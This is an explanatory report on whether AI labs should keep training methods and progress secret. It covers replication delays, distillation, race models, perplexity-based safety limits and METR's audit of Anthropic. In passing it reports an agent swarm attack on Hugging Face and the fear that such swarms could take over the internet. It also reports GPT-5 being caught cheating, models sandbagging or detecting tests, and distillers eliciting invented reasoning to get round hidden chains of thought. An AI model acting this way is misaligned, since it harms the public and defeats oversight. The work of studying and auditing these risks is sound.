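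These delays don't show how long a method can stay secret, because OpenAI had published most of GPT-3's method, though not the training code. Cottier found that the main obstacle for other developers was getting enough compute, followed by finding engineers who could train such large models. He estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, while OPT-175B's cost only $1.7 million, largely because Meta had newer chips. Smaller groups would therefore have struggled to copy GPT-3 quickly even if OpenAI had published every detail.

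DeepMind and Google already had the computers, data and engineers. According to Cottier, they had not realized how useful models like GPT-3 were or how predictably language models improved as they were made larger. He ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the most important accelerator, ahead of donated compute and open-source training tools.

The table gives his estimates for particular details. EleutherAI, which appears in several rows, was an independent research group that tried to replicate GPT-3 but produced only a smaller model.

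| Detail | Estimated effect | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| The papers on GPT-3 and on how performance improves with scale (published) | Without them, another developer would have needed about 6 months to make either discovery | 1 to 18 months |
| All the training settings of a model like GPT-3 (published) | Saved 8% of the compute needed to replicate it | 1% to 20% |
| GPT-3's settings, as used by EleutherAI (published) | Shortened its project by 1 month | 0 to 3 months |
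| Training code (withheld) | Delayed EleutherAI by 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
| Training code (withheld) | Delayed Meta by 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Large datasets and the code to process them (withheld) | Delayed EleutherAI by 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |

The most valuable detail was the general finding that scale works, which anyone could understand from one sentence. A lab can hardly keep that finding secret while advertising the model that demonstrates it. Withholding code, by contrast, held back a volunteer group much more than it held back Meta.

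Cottier warned that he had generalised from a few similar cases and that many of his conclusions rested on argument and intuition more than hard evidence. He finished most of the research before ChatGPT appeared and investors put far more money into the field. He favoured more secrecy. He thought that OpenAI and DeepMind had significantly slowed others by holding back the GPT-3 paper for about four months and the Gopher paper for about nine, but he didn't estimate by how much.

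GPT-4 is a better test of secrecy, because OpenAI kept its method private. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and finds that the first open-weight model to match GPT-4 was Meta's Llama 3 405B, released 16 months later. Meta had taken longer to match the model whose method was published. But by 2024 it had much more hardware and a stronger commercial reason to try, so the faster match doesn't show that OpenAI gained nothing from secrecy.

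### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reported that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and placed among the top 500 US students in a qualifier for the national mathematics olympiad. It explained in general terms that OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to think productively before answering, and it showed that o1 improved with more of this training and with more time to think.

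OpenAI kept the algorithm, training problems and amount of compute behind o1 secret. It also hid the model's raw chain of thought, partly for competitive advantage. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison complained that customers had to pay for reasoning they couldn't see. Hiding the chain of thought denied rivals the most useful examples for distillation, but they still knew that the approach worked and roughly what it was.

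DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, four months after OpenAI released an early version of o1, and published a report on how it trained R1. During R1's reinforcement learning, a program checked the final answers, so nobody had to write out the reasoning for the model to copy. R1 was the first really capable open-weight reasoning model, though it didn't fully catch up with OpenAI's on the WeirdML benchmark.

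Four months is a poor measure of how long OpenAI's secret lasted. OpenAI must have developed the method well before announcing the model, so it kept the secret for longer than that. DeepSeek had also published work on reinforcement learning for mathematics in early 2024, before it could have read anything about o1. DeepSeek may already have been close to the same discovery, in which case the announcement mainly gave it a reason to work faster.

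DeepSeek disclosed more on 17 September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on R1. The January report had omitted the training cost and hardware, according to heise online's *Deepseek-R1*. The new version gave a cost of $294,000 and said the training used 512 Nvidia H800 chips. DeepSeek had already spent roughly $6 million on the model it started from, CGTN (2025) reported. Teaching the model to reason added only about 5% to the cost, so any developer with a good base model could afford to try the method once it was public.

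Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed DeepSeek's paper, said that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", meaning that others could now verify and improve its algorithms, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* questions the paper's claims about innovation and cost and the quality of its peer review, and raises the possibility that the training data was contaminated.

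OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. DeepSeek stated in the *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying other models' reasoning examples, but acknowledged that its base model had probably absorbed some AI-generated text from the web, according to Particle.news' *Nature Publishes DeepSeek R1 Paper, Detailing $294,000 Training and H800 Cluster*. Both companies could be partly right, since the base model may have benefited from OpenAI's outputs while DeepSeek developed the reinforcement learning itself. DeepSeek would have found o1's raw reasoning particularly hard to copy because OpenAI had hidden it.

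### Copying a model through its answers

US labs made more detailed accusations in 2026. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs allegedly bought access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of ordinary customers.

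According to Anthropic, MiniMax and Moonshot concentrated on coding and on tasks in which a model uses other software. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria to provide rewards for reinforcement learning. It also asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This gets around hidden reasoning, because the rival gets a plausible chain of thought even if it never sees the real one. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

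Anthropic said it was highly confident in its attributions, which it based on internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. But it didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check its attributions. None of the three labs appears to have published a detailed reply.

Even if the attributions are right, it isn't clear how much the labs gained. Anthropic claims that the labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models, but it counted exchanges without measuring how much they improved the rival models. DeepSeek, the best known of the three labs, accounted for about 1% of the exchanges. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it supports limits on chip exports to China and argues that distillation makes those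 limits look less effective than they are.

Distillation is common and often legitimate, for example when a lab uses its own large model to train a cheaper one. Lichtenberg (2026) places the accusations in a long debate about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. For a lab deciding what to publish, the legal question matters less than how much rivals can gain by asking the model questions. If they can get much of what they want this way, withholding the training method protects less than it seems to while the lab sells access to the model. Rivals can't query a model that the lab keeps entirely to itself.

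### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers have tried to measure how quickly other developers catch up by comparing open-weight models with closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a general index of capability. Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three months in Epoch's October 2025 estimate.

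The gap seems larger for hacking. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated it at six to seven months in October 2026.

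AISI and its American counterpart also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it far behind the leading US models at exploiting software flaws, The Decoder reported. The Decoder suggested that distillation, which means training on another model's answers, might explain the gap. That would make sense if US labs block many answers about exploiting flaws, because a rival couldn't train on them.

A four-month gap means that an open-weight model has reached the score a closed model had four months earlier, not that its developer will match today's best model in four months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model was already at 60. Public test scores may also overstate how capable open-weight models are if their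 developers train for those tests.

Another approach is to estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given level of ability falls. An earlier study by Ho and colleagues put the reduction at about 3-fold a year for pretraining between 2012 and 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and included post-training. It estimates a reduction of 16-fold to 60-fold a year by drawing a line through the models that got the most ability from their compute.

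| Yearly reduction | Compute needed after four months | After one year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 69% of the original | 33% |
| 16-fold | 40% | 6% |
| 60-fold | 26% | 2% |

If the higher estimates are roughly right, a rival can soon match an old model without learning how its developer built it. But these figures measure how fast followers catch up, which is easier than leading because followers can use published work, distillation and better data. Some of the apparent progress may also come from training models for the tests or letting them use more compute when they answer.

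None of these measures isolates the effect of secrecy. Open-weight developers may be behind because they have fewer chips, worse data or less experienced staff, and publishing a method would fix none of those problems. Distilling closed models may also have brought them closer than their own research would have. Release dates also distort the comparison, since closed labs may keep their best models private for months.

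To isolate the effect of secrecy, researchers would need to compare similar methods, some published and some withheld, and find out when each rival began using them. Only the labs have those dates. But the available figures suggest that a leading lab shouldn't expect secrecy alone to hold back a well-funded rival for years. They don't rule out a delay of a few months, which could be enough for some safety work.

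### One group can end the secret

Once several groups know a method, any one of them can publish it. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) showed why this could lead to too much publication even if every group wants what is best for everyone. Each group has to estimate whether publishing would do more good than harm, and some will be too optimistic. The most optimistic group publishes, and the others can't undo it.

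If each group independently has a probability q of wrongly deciding that a harmful release would be good, the chance that at least one of n groups publishes is

1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose the true value of publishing is −1, and each group's estimate is off by a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single group has about a 16% chance of thinking the release worthwhile. The chance that at least one group publishes is 58% with five groups and 82% with ten, even though each group is as careful as before. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the similar "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overpaid, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

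The journal version, *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), proposes a principle that would discourage groups from acting alone. The EA Forum's *Unilateralist's curse* lists practical ways to do this, such as deciding together, consulting the others first or deferring to their judgement. A lab that wanted to publish a powerful training method could ask the other labs that knew the method whether they had seen a danger that the first lab had missed.

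*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that people who act without permission have often been right, and notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. This objection is serious when the majority benefits from silence, as labs with valuable secrets do. But a lab can publish a withheld method later and can't withdraw one it has already published, which favours some caution.

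The model's assumption of good intentions fits AI companies badly. A company that is behind can gain customers and recruits by publishing, while making the leader's secret worthless. Altman considered releasing an AI model in 2022 partly to discourage competitors. A leader should therefore expect some rivals to publish even if those rivals have judged the risks correctly or haven't thought about them.

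A simple calculation shows how the number of groups affects a secret's life. If ten groups hold it and each independently has a 5% chance of revealing it in any year, the chance that it gets out within a year is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

| Groups that know | Out within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 23% |
| 3 | 14% | 26% | 54% |
| 10 | 40% | 64% | 92% |

The 5% is invented, and real groups aren't independent. They may use the same cloud provider or contractor, so that a single break-in exposes all of them. If they always leaked together, the yearly risk would be 5% however many groups there were. If no two ever leaked in the same year, it would be 50% for ten groups. The true yearly risk for ten groups with a 5% risk each must lie between these figures.

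Groups also react to each other, so the 5% won't stay constant. A lab that expects a competitor to publish may publish first to get the credit. Over time, more groups will discover the method independently, while those that have stayed silent for several years have shown that they are fairly discreet. By then many frontier methods will be out of date, so the risk in the first year or two matters most.

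## Whether labs should publish how far they have got

A competitor that learns a lab's training methods can use them to build better models. News of how far the lab has got gives the competitor much less to copy, so the harm from publishing it depends on how the competitor reacts. A competitor that learns it is a month behind might skip some safety tests to get ahead, while one that learns it is two years behind might see no point in hurrying.

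### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used a simple mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* to work out how rivals would react. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how careful to be.

- Each team has a capability, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
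- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels make no difference.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works.

The number e measures the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI works when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1. Skimping on safety can raise a team's score by at most 1, so when µ is large, capability usually matters more than risk-taking.

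Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by changing only its own.

### Two teams that know each other's capability

Suppose the leader has capability x, its rival has capability y, and the gap between them is Δ = x − y. If the leader chooses safety s, its score is x − s. To beat that score, the rival has to choose safety below s − Δ.

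The rival would therefore get slightly less than s − Δ by overtaking. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It has no reason to overtake as long as

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as possible while still winning, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if the gap is at least as large as e. When the gap is smaller than e,

chance of disaster = 1 − Δ/e

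For example, suppose the leader's capability is 1.5, the rival's is 1.1, and the enmity is 0.5. The gap is 0.4, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20%. The rival could win only by cutting its safety level below 0.4. It already gets 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 by losing, so it has no reason to try. If the leader chose 0.9 instead, the rival could win with a safety level just under 0.5 and would prefer that to the 0.45 it would get by losing, so the leader would risk losing by being more careful.

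In the same example, if the leader published its methods and this raised the rival's capability from 1.1 to 1.3, the gap would fall to 0.2 and the chance of disaster would rise to 60%. If the leader published only its progress, the gap would stay at 0.4 and the rival would learn how large it was.

### What changes when the teams know less

Now suppose neither team knows even its own capability. They have the same information, so they choose the same safety level, and each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But half the time it would have won anyway with a safer AI, so the cut also loses it ε/2 on average. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(2e). If that number is above 1, both teams choose complete safety.

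A team that knows only its own capability chooses s = x/(1 + e), again up to a maximum of 1. Stronger teams can therefore be more careful, while weak teams cut corners because they expect to be behind.

The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, averaged over all the capabilities they might have.

| µ | Enmity | Neither knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
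|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Knowing more can be dangerous because two very capable teams may find out that they are close in capability. With µ = 4, an enmity of 1, and capabilities of 3.5 and 3.3, both teams choose complete safety if each knows only its own capability. If each also knows the other's, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

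Secrecy is worse in other cases. A leader with a capability of 1.6 whose rival has 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.8 if it doesn't know how weak the rival is, but would choose complete safety if it knew.

When each team knows only its own capability, a dangerous race requires a weak winner, which means both teams have to be weak. When they know both capabilities, the race is dangerous whenever they are close, however good they are. With µ at least 1 + e, the average risks are

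only its own capability known: (1 + e)²/(3µ²)

both capabilities known: e/µ − e²/(3µ²)

As µ grows, the risk with private information falls roughly as 1/µ², while the risk with public information falls only as 1/µ. More competitors make public information riskier, because the top two are more likely to be close. With five teams instead of two, the 23% in the table becomes 45%. But public information is safer than private when µ and enmity are both low, as in the table's last row.

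The safest case, in which labs don't know how far they have got, is also the hardest to preserve. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to it, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. A lab that can forecast a model's loss before training it knows more than that, so frontier labs today mostly have to choose between keeping information about their progress private and making it public.

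### A race with some luck in it

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped this assumption. Their model has two states competing to build a military technology, such as a biological weapon or a powerful AI system, and the one with the lower score sometimes gets there first. If the difference between the scores is d,

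chance that the higher score wins = 1/(1 + exp(−m × d))

They call m the decisiveness of the race. When the scores differ by 0.2, the higher-scoring state wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and almost always if m is 50.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is less risky than private information unless decisiveness is high. When decisiveness is low, luck matters a lot and cutting corners does little for a state's chance of winning, so even close rivals have less reason to do it. In their plotted example, with µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is riskier only when decisiveness (m) is above 6. Even then the difference may be small. For the same µ and enmity, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, which leave out luck, give a chance of disaster of about 49% whether information is public or private.

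They illustrate the harm of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States hurried to catch up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles, compared with its own 40. The history fits the theory up to that point, but the United States kept building after it learned that it was far ahead, and it had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

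In another case, secrecy seems to have prevented a race. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme, and no rival raced to match it. By contrast, the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik publicly in October 1957, and the United States, which turned out to be close behind, sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later. These examples show how information can affect the speed of a race, but they give little evidence of whether anyone took fewer precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues also chose them to illustrate the model, so they aren't a test of it.

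It is unclear how decisive the race between AI labs is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an improved version of an existing one and developers know how effort turns into results. Pretraining seems to fit this description, since labs can predict the loss from the compute. But a company whose model comes out a few weeks after a competitor's can still sell it, so there may be no single winner.

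This could change if AI systems start building their successors, because a lead of a few weeks might then grow until nobody could catch up. If so, the case for hiding progress would get stronger as AI systems improve. But the model does not account for rivals who agree to slow down, and by late 2026 the heads of several labs had said they wanted to do that.

### A proposal to slow down, and a number to do it with

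In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. First, he said AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had convinced him that a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

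Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026 he considered the models an almost endless source of insight, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that every frontier lab admit embedded evaluators and that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would then seek a global arrangement. He didn't specify how to measure the rate of progress.

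Two months later, on 22 November, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure and listed the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. He linked to Amodei's essay in support of shared safeguards, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* noted.

Log-perplexity is a model's average error in predicting the next token. Perplexity is exp(log-perplexity), assuming natural logarithms, and is easier to picture. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

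| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What was new, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive use of a chain of thought |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| Models still to come | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" in the 0.68–0.70 window, but doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also expects that models will get better at noticing when someone is testing or training them, and that current ways of checking alignment will work less well.

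He therefore wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models before anyone first uses them. He also wants common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading the chain of thought. He argues that this is urgent because AI could produce many advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, much as it suddenly began solving mathematics problems. The loss of OpenAI's models was already falling much faster in 2026, though he attributes this mostly to long-term research and compute and less to automation. He judged that the urgency outweighed the disadvantage of showing competitors where OpenAI stands.

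### Who followed OpenAI

Microsoft published its own score soon afterwards. thezvi quotes its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, who said the company had tested its model MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's evaluation data, with OpenAI's permission, and got 0.819. He said this was in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft and OpenAI use the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), so their scores are directly comparable.

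Microsoft had already given some details of what appears to be the same model. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Microsoft pretrained it on 16,000 Nvidia chips for 38 days, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). A rival that also knows the loss can estimate how efficiently Microsoft used its compute. OpenAI revealed less by publishing losses without compute figures, so a lab can limit what its progress reveals about its methods by choosing which numbers to publish together.

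Microsoft appears to be the only company that has followed OpenAI so far, and its position was unusual because it owns part of OpenAI and holds a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property until 2032. Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the evaluation data "a special case".

Several people urged Anthropic to publish too. Ajeya Cotra of METR, which had recently estimated how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, hoped that other companies would follow OpenAI. Nathan Calvin, a commentator whom thezvi quotes, suspected that the unredacted version of METR's report already contained Anthropic's scores. He argued that OpenAI's decision to publish showed that such numbers can't be very commercially sensitive. The decision doesn't quite show that, because OpenAI acknowledged that publishing had a downside and did it anyway. A lab whose score was unexpectedly good or bad might also have more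 to lose by publishing.

### Limits from the stock market

Anthropic may have had a legal reason to stay silent. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the company listed its shares on Nasdaq around 19 November. That was only days before OpenAI's post, and thezvi points out that Anthropic was then in a quiet period until 14 December, during which a newly listed company is careful about what it says in public.

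He also mentions Section 11 of the US Securities Act, which lets investors sue if a company's registration statement, the document it files before listing, contained a false statement or left out an important fact. If Anthropic published its losses now, investors could ask why the figures weren't in that document and challenge every choice that went into calculating them.

This is a commentator's reading of the law, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have given it as a reason. The quiet period could explain a delay of about three weeks but not a permanent refusal. It also didn't stop Amodei from publishing a long essay on 30 November and announcing that Anthropic had postponed its next pretraining run. Investors presumably cared about that at least as much as a loss figure.

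The Section 11 problem lasts longer, and any lab that goes public while withholding figures like these would face it. Anthropic said in its registration statement that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", which suggests that its lawyers had thought about how investors might read his safety proposals. Labs that expect to go public could reduce the problem by publishing progress figures regularly beforehand.

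### Would the number work as a limit?

Even if every lab published its loss, the figures would be hard to compare because models can split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one splits it into 400 tokens and the other into 300. If the first has a log-perplexity of 0.80, the second has one of about 1.07, because the same total error is spread over fewer tokens. That difference is larger than the improvement from GPT-3.5 to the model that scored 0.76.

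Suleyman suggested that labs might have to report bits per byte instead:

bits per byte = (tokens × log-perplexity)/(bytes × ln 2)

Both models in the example score about 0.38 on this measure. But labs would still need to test on the same text, and Pachocki's figures were measured on OpenAI's internal code. OpenAI could hardly give that code to every competitor, and if it published the code, future models could memorise it.

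PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers say a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate. That is true, but Pachocki claims only that better prediction tends to bring new abilities, which may be dangerous even in a model that still makes mistakes. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph might be an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that the amount of test data is small.

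A more serious problem, as Pachocki accepts, is that the loss doesn't reflect anything labs do after pretraining. GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, so if the labs had agreed in 2023 not to go below GPT-4's loss, OpenAI could have developed its reasoning models up to late 2025 while barely exceeding the limit. A limit on loss alone would also encourage labs to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to cover progress made after pretraining, and he hasn't said what they are.

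He also points out that nobody knows the lowest possible loss, because part of any text is unpredictable. If it were 0.60 on OpenAI's code, the step from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the remaining avoidable error, compared with 21% for the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. If it were 0.30, the figures would be 13% and 12%. So developers can't assume that equal steps in loss bring equal increases in ability, and a series of limits at regular intervals could allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

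One clear advantage of a limit on loss over a limit on compute is that it accounts for improvements in pretraining. Labs keep finding ways to train better models with the same compute, and a compute limit would not reflect those gains.

In his second essay, Amodei instead proposed that the law stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that he wants a qualified agency, such as the US government's AI testing centre CAISI, to set the thresholds, and that he proposed no values himself. Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date either. The two labs therefore agreed that there should be limits but had not yet agreed on what to measure.

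### Publishing in order to reach an agreement

Armstrong and colleagues' result seems to count against Pachocki's decision to publish the figures, because rivals who learn that they are close to OpenAI may cut corners to pass it. But the result assumes that each team acts alone and can't make a binding promise, and Pachocki published the figures to help developers make one.

In the earlier example, where the labs have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader gets 0.8 and its rival gets 0.4. If both promised complete safety and kept the promise, the leader would still win, but there would be no disaster. The leader would get 1 and the rival 0.5, so both would be better off.

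But the rival would be tempted to cheat. If the leader kept to complete safety, the rival could secretly cut its own safety to just under 0.6 and win. It would get almost 0.6 instead of 0.5. The chance of disaster would be slightly over 40%, twice what it was without the agreement, so an agreement that nobody can check may be worse than none.

If the enmity were 1, the rival would get nothing from the leader's success, however safe the AI was, so it would have no reason to sign unless the leader offered it something. *The IAEA Solution* analyses pacts in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer, but when being first is very valuable, whether it holds depends on how far ahead the leader is. Countries that hide their progress would therefore find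 it hard to tell whether they could make such a pact.

Labs negotiating a limit need similar information. A limit of 0.70 would restrict them little at first if none had reached it, but a lab that had already passed it would probably refuse, or sign without disclosing this. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

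Knowing how far each lab has got doesn't make their promises binding. Labs could train a model below the limit and not report it. Amodei expects voluntary standards to work better if embedded evaluators can verify them, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But thezvi observes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that labs are not giving evaluators the same access as employees, partly to protect their intellectual property. Secrecy about methods can therefore make an agreement about progress harder to enforce. Amodei also warns that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals can agree on.

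In the meantime, OpenAI has taken a risk by going first. Its rivals now know more about its position, and it has learned only Microsoft's in return. There is no public sign that anyone has cut corners as a result, but outsiders probably wouldn't see that within a few weeks.

The risk is small for models that are already on sale, because competitors can test those themselves. Labs have little safety reason to hide those models' scores, and publishing them would let everyone work out how to compare labs before a limit depends on the comparison. The danger in the race model mainly concerns unreleased systems, because a rival might not know how close it was unless the figures were published. A lab could reasonably offer to publish its figures for those systems if its main competitors do the same, and treat a refusal as a sign that they aren't ready for a shared limit.

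## Whether outsiders can check safety claims without the details

If several labs agreed to limit their progress, or one of them announced that its newest model was safe, outsiders would reasonably want to check. But much of the evidence about a frontier model also shows how the lab made it. Critics of secrecy therefore argue that a lab can't hide its methods and still expect anyone to rely on its safety claims.

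Checking a safety claim can require knowing how the model was trained. For example, a lab might say that a model is too weak at biology to help with a weapon because it did badly on a test. A sceptic would want to know that the model hadn't done badly on purpose. She could look for signs of this in its chain of thought, but she would also need to know whether the lab had trained the model to keep such signs out of it.

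The argument is incomplete because a lab can publish some evidence without revealing anything useful about its methods, and can show the rest to an auditor privately. How much secrecy hinders outside checks therefore depends on the claim and on who is checking it.

### Who can check what

Anyone with an account can test a claim that a released model refuses to write malicious software, even if the lab reveals nothing about how it trained the model. The claim is false if the model writes such software even once, but a thousand refusals don't prove that it will refuse the next request.

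The public can't check how well an unreleased model scores or how much compute went into it, but an auditor can if the lab lets her run the model or read the lab's records. Everyone else then has to trust the auditor, which is better than trusting the lab only if she is competent, independent and free to publish any disagreement with the lab.

Nobody outside the lab can fully check a claim that the auditor has seen everything relevant. The auditor might notice that two documents contradict each other, but she can't ask for a file she doesn't know exists.

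A single audit can mix strong checks with weak ones. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR used AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 when evaluating the model. The review caught GPT-5 cheating many times and helped METR conclude that it was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. The checklist may be the weaker check, because METR could read the reasoning itself but might have had only OpenAI's word for the answers.

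METR left some details of the checklist out of its public report on GPT-5, along with longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Lucas Sato said in a comment on LessWrong that none of these redactions had affected METR's conclusions. A year later, METR could not give the same assurance about its work at Anthropic.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI greatly accelerates AI development, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them. The study took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

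*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's list of what it had been able to see. The list included test scores for unreleased models, sample test tasks, training compute in many areas, and records of how efficiently Anthropic had used data and computers over the years. METR also saw headcounts, internal surveys, the amount of code staff had produced, spending on AI agents, and documents about research AI had done by itself. It interviewed about 15 key employees.

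Anthropic refused a small number of requests because it considered the information too sensitive, and some subjects were off limits in the interviews. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers who it believed knew the most about measuring the acceleration there. The two researchers collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on METR's work. An outside team could hardly have understood so much in eleven weeks without this help, but the arrangement also gave Anthropic's staff some influence over what METR looked at.

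### About twice as fast

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In the year from October 2025, Anthropic therefore made about as much progress as it would have made in 23 months at the old pace, with a range of 18 to 34 months.

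That interval doesn't cover every source of doubt. Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the data gave METR estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

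| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, when it released Opus 5.5 in September | at least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, when it released Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, including newer unreleased models | 1.9 |
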